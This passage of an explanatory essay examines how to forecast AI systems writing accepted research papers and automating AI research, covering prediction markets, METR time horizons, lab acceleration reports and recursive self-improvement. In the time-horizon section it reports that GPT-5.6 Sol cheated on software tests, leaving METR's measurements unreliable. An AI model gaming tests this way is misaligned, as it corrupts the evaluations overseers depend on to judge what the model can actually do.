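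The rule restricts who writes the text but allows AI tools in the research behind it. A paper could comply if an AI system developed the whole argument and a person rewrote it, but it would break the rule if a person developed the argument and an LLM wrote it up. In either case, a forecasting question about AI-written text would resolve the opposite way from one about AI research. The rule applies only to position papers, and the main programme has its own policy on LLMs.

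The Agents4Science conference, by contrast, required an AI first author. If the Metaculus question had included it among its venues, the question would have resolved Yes in October 2025.

At venues with bans, an AI system's paper can get in only if its origin is kept secret. One commenter on the philosophy market doubted that journals would accept submissions from AI systems by 2028. In that case, for the market to resolve Yes, an academic would have to pose as the author and later confess, at some risk to their career. That confession may never come, so a question can stay open long after the event it describes.

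Some papers may already fit this description. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel writes that reputable conferences have accepted papers that researchers produced with agent systems. He deliberately doesn't link to the systems, and without knowing which papers he means, nobody can check how much people contributed or use the claim to settle a prediction market. In his own trials, a coding agent given a few starting papers and a general outline of the research process produced a plausible submission in a few hours.

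### Forecasting policy as well as ability

To answer a question about AI authorship, forecasters have to predict at least whether a system can write a good enough paper and whether a venue will publish it with the AI's name on it. One forecaster might see a 90% chance of a good enough paper before 2028 and a 70% chance that a conference would then list the AI as an author, while another puts the chances at 70% and 90%. Both would arrive at 63%, the June 2026 figure on Metaculus, despite disagreeing about how capable AI systems will be.

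Even this calculation gives too much weight to AI's research ability. If a conference changed its rules, it could publish a paper that listed an LLM as a minor co-author even though people did nearly all the work. Going by the question's title, that paper would count, while a paper like *Tempest*, for which Zochi did most of the research, would not.

Only one question of this kind has a known result, and that result depended heavily on the rules. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025* (2025) covered the same three conferences, with a deadline at the end of 2025. Traders on Kalshi, a real-money betting exchange, exchanged about $30,000 on this market. To resolve Yes, a published paper had to list an AI as an author, and preprints did not count. The market resolved No, although in the same year workshop reviewers recommended one of The AI Scientist's manuscripts,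 ACL accepted *Tempest*, and Agents4Science accepted dozens of papers with AI first authors. The market's result alone could easily give the false impression that AI systems had made no progress in writing papers.

Other questions leave out the authorship condition. One, listed among the related markets on Manifold's *When will the average number of submissions to top AI conferences*, is whether more than one top machine-learning conference will accept an "AI generated research paper". In February 2026, traders put the chance at 60% by 2027, 72% by 2028 and 83% by 2030. The 2028 figure is higher than the 63% on Metaculus four months later, even though the Manifold question requires acceptance at more than one conference. The authorship rules may have lowered the Metaculus figure, but the two sites also have different users, and an "AI generated" paper could involve a good deal of human help.

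One Manifold question avoids the policy problem because it doesn't require a venue to accept the paper. In April 2026, traders gave a 63% chance that by March 2030 an AI system would be able to produce, on its own and for at most $100,000, a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*. The system would not have to be an author or submit the paper, but someone would have to judge whether the paper was good enough, as peer reviewers normally do.

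A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested separate forecasts for each discipline and tier of journal, with the AI's autonomy measured on a separate scale. The reader expected journals to require human authors for a while. With separate forecasts, a change in journal policy would no longer be mistaken for a change in what AI can do.

### A quick Yes and an overdue answer

The Manifold market *Will Terence Tao publish a Math paper* was on whether the mathematician would publish a paper before 2028 acknowledging that AI had solved a result. The probability was 28% in mid-October 2025, and the market resolved Yes on 6 November, far sooner than its traders expected. It had only about a dozen traders, so 28% was hardly a consensus. The condition was easy to meet under existing rules, because a human author could sign the paper and credit the AI in the text.

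The market on papers that are more than 90% AI-written had a deadline at the end of 2024, but in May 2025 it was still unresolved, at 75%. The 90% condition is hard to verify unless the authors keep a record of every draft. To allow for this, the rules accept a paper that the press widely reports as AI-written, but press reports can be imprecise. For example, The Decoder described The AI Scientist's withdrawn manuscript as accepted.

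### Experts and superforecasters on AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the results of FRI's survey from November and December 2025, which was partly about whether AI will speed up its own development.

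FRI used the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, as an indicator. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure nearly five years early, solving 33% of one quarter's set soon after the survey closed. FRI says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets.

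FRI concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its September 2025 paper found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the older benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The panel's forecasts varied widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030. The two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

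A reader's comment under FRI's post makes the result look less surprising. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and the median forecast of 14% means about two. When FRI asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those already solved.

With so few problems, luck also affects the score. Five correct answers out of 15 give a 95% interval of about 12% to 62% for the true success rate. If the best score on any quarter's set counts, one lucky set can permanently raise the result. The experts' forecast was clearly too low for the question as FRI wrote it, but a single set of 15 problems can't show how far they underestimated the models' general ability.

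Programming is also only part of research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but not the scientific judgement. Even if experts underestimate progress in programming, they may be right, or even too optimistic, about how soon an AI system will choose a good question and detect when its experiment is too weak to answer it.

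## How can the next steps be forecast?

For a question such as "Will a leading conference accept a paper by an AI system before 2029?", the simplest way to separate the system's ability from venues' policies is to estimate a probability for each step towards a Yes.

### Four probabilities instead of one

Up to four things have to happen:

1. Some system can write a paper that clears the venue's bar.
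2. Someone submits such a paper with the attribution that the question requires.
3. The venue accepts at least one of the submitted papers.
4. The people involved disclose what they did, and someone checks their account.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so a forecaster can multiply them to get the chance that every step happens. The numbers below are illustrative. In the first row, the question requires a named AI author, which most venues forbid, so the chance of a suitable submission is only 0.4. In the second row, a person can be the named author and credit the system in the text.

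| Rule on authorship | System can write it | Someone submits it | Venue accepts one | First three steps | With a 0.5 chance of disclosure and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must be an author | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| No such rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Dropping the authorship rule doubles the forecast without any change in the system's ability, and requiring disclosure and checking halves it.

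The authorship rule also makes a No less informative. Suppose, for simplicity, that papers below the bar never get in. With the rule, the answer would be No 64% of the time even if a capable system existed, so a No lowers the estimated chance that one exists only from 90% to 85%. Without the rule, a No would lower it to 72%.

The third probability rises with the number of submissions, so a system can produce a Yes while failing most of the time.

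### What time horizons measure

The first probability depends partly on how long and complicated a project a system can finish. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

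The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep working. It also averages very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

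*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Yamada and colleagues cite this trend as a reason to expect many of The AI Scientist's coding and debugging problems to disappear soon. By February 2026, the estimated horizon had reached about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate for the company's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

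METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating a model's limit requires both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails, and METR has few that are hard enough. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

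The uncertainty was large even below that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and METR considers none of those values reliable. In September 2026, METR's public chart still ended with Mythos Preview, which it had added in May.

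Three months of full-time research is about 500 hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. By rough extrapolation, the horizon would reach that length in about April 2029 if it doubles every seven months, or in January 2028 if it now doubles every four.

Even then, the system would have a 50% chance of finishing a three-month project that someone else had specified. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, so they leave out choosing a question and deciding whether the answer matters. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Horizons vary between kinds of work too, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

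Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark greatly exaggerates what agents can do in practice. He cites records of real tasks inside AI companies, where agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at a length of about four hours.

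Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed. The people METR times are new to each task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, so Naam's exact ratios are doubtful. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and real requests are often vaguer than benchmark tasks. A workshop paper probably falls somewhere between a benchmark task and a real request. An agent can start the paper without knowing a company's code or history, but nobody gives the agent a precise goal.

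### What the laboratories report

The companies that build these systems also measure how much research the systems do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

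The same report shows that the intern still often needs human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. But very little of what they wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The intern therefore does much of what ScientistTwo does, but little of the work that was hard for the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment.

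Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means AL4, where the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No part of the work had reached AL5.

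Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Rating this many tasks by hand would be slow, but the index would be more convincing if people outside the company had checked a sample of the ratings.

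Neither measure shows how much faster the models are improving. Anthropic's own estimates of that speed-up had stayed below 2 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

In November an outside group, METR, produced a higher estimate than Anthropic's. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is higher partly because METR included unreleased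 models.

METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Naam notes that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the gain to greater spending and other inputs.

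The result also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot resolve these differences, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

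METR's evidence is still better than a company's account alone, and it points to a real acceleration of uncertain size. It is much weaker evidence about research AI does independently. Staff told METR that progress came mainly from people working with AI, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

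### Why a paper is a weak sign of automated AI research

A laboratory that wants to automate its own research needs changes that make its models better or cheaper, but reviewers judge whether a manuscript is clear, new and convincing. A paper can therefore score well with reviewers and be of no use to the laboratory. "Compositional Regularization", for example, scored above a workshop's threshold although its experiment could not have detected a benefit.

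Conversely, a small, unoriginal improvement can be worth a lot of money if it works. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 recorded improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version.

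Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that human contributors spend roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain, so these two models were roughly competitive with people at small budgets, but above about $3,300 people were still better value than even the best model.

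The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. A laboratory would adopt any unoriginal idea that worked, even though a conference reviewer might reject it for lack of novelty. Conversely, a well-written paper might have presented GPT-5's noise as a discovery, and a reviewer without the logs could easily have believed it.

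Producing more doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But its models are improving at perhaps twice their earlier rate. One reason for the gap may be human code review, which The Decoder describes as the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

The best reply is that writing papers and improving models both require an agent to know the literature, write working code, diagnose failed experiments and decide what to try next. A system that cannot do these things well enough to write a paper is unlikely to be able to run a laboratory's research.

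Repeated failure to get an AI-written paper accepted would be stronger evidence about the future of AI research than a success would be. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2029. An AI-written main-track paper before then is 95% likely if they will, and still 80% likely if they won't, because producing a paper is easier. With these illustrative numbers, an acceptance raises the 20% only to 23%, while a failure to get any paper accepted, despite serious attempts, lowers it to 6%.

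### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI could speed up research without the process feeding on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

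a + b × c > 1

Here "algorithmic efficiency" means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The three numbers are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- a is the direct effect of higher efficiency on the pace of further improvements. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find.
- b is the effect of more capable AI systems on the pace of improvements.
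- c is the effect of higher efficiency on the systems' capabilities.

For example, if a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the total is 0.82. Each gain then leads to a smaller proportional gain, and the acceleration dies out. If b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.06 and the process speeds up. It can slow down again if computing power for experiments runs short, or if people have to do some part of the research because AI systems lack the judgement for it.

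Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4 and a 15% gain by about four, so the shortfall is considerable. But the gain per point has been rising, and their model does not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

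Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the estimate "very loose". They think the most uncertain part of the model is b, the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress.

METR's finding that progress has doubled does not show that the threshold has been crossed. The threshold concerns what would happen if training compute stopped growing, and Anthropic's is still growing, even if its growth has not accelerated. The blogger thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the recent trend will continue, but under the model it might not, for several reasons.

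A peer-reviewed paper provides almost no evidence about b unless its result helps to build better models. A forecaster of automated AI research would learn more from the share of a laboratory's technical advances that AI systems produced. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this figure, among others.

### Three questions for 2027 to 2029

For now, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as the Georgetown research group CSET observes in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. Better questions would require a planned trial, with rules that everyone knows in advance:

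1. By the end of 2027, will workshops accept at least half of an AI system's papers when nobody selects the best ones?
2. By the end of 2028, will the main track of a leading conference accept an AI system's papers about as often as other submissions?
3. By the end of 2029, will an AI system improve the training of AI models more than human researchers with the same budget?

| | Workshops, 2027 | Main track, 2028 | Working improvements, 2029 |
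|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Workshops at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, with the organisers' consent | Main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, with the organisers' consent | 20 open projects with a public measure of progress, such as the NanoGPT speedrun |
| Sample | 60 papers, drawn at random from everything the system finishes in one announced run | 40 papers, which the system picks from its own drafts | 20 contests, one per project, between the system and a human team |
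| Permitted human help | Naming a research area and setting a budget | The same; the system also writes the rebuttals | Choosing the projects and the budget; the system decides what to try |
| Audit | Outsiders read all the logs and rerun the code behind every accepted paper | The same, and experts search for uncredited earlier work | Outsiders repeat each result with new random seeds and on a larger model |
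| Yes if | At least 30 papers are accepted and pass the audit | At least 12 papers are accepted and pass the audit | The system's confirmed gain is larger in at least 15 contests |

In the first two trials, human reviewers would judge the papers without knowing which ones came from the system. The organisers would make a final decision on each paper before anyone withdrew it, to avoid the uncertainty over whether The AI Scientist's manuscript would have been accepted. None of the forecasting questions requires an AI to be an author.

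Each question should be void if nobody runs the trial, so that a lack of volunteers or a conference's refusal doesn't count as a failure of the system. Forecasters could separately estimate the chance that a trial takes place.

If the workshop question resolves Yes, it would provide the success rate that all the 2025 announcements lacked. Thirty acceptances out of 60 would put the true rate between about 37% and 63%, so luck and human selection could not explain the result. A Yes would not show that the papers were important, because workshops accept most of what they receive. If reviewers accepted only five or six, human selection probably accounted for much of the earlier success. Twenty-eight acceptances would also resolve the question No but would suggest a much higher success rate, so the organisers should publish the number of acceptances as well as the Yes or No.

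The main-track question tests whether a system can choose a worthwhile problem and defend its answer. Its threshold of 12 allows for reviewers' mistakes. If every paper were below the bar and had a 17% chance of getting in, as in the NeurIPS experiment, 12 or more of the 40 would get in only 3% of the time, even before the audit, so a Yes would be strong evidence of main-track ability. A system whose papers deserved and achieved a 35% acceptance rate would pass about 80% of the time, so a narrow No could be bad luck.

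The 2029 question is the closest of the three to what a laboratory needs, because presentation doesn't affect the result. If the system and the human teams were equally good, the system would win 15 or more contests only 2% of the time. A Yes would show that the system can find improvements that work, at a competitive price, once people have set the goal, but not that the gains carry over to the largest models or that progress has become self-sustaining. If the main-track answer were Yes and this one were clearly No, AI systems would have learned to satisfy reviewers before they could outdo human researchers at improving AI.
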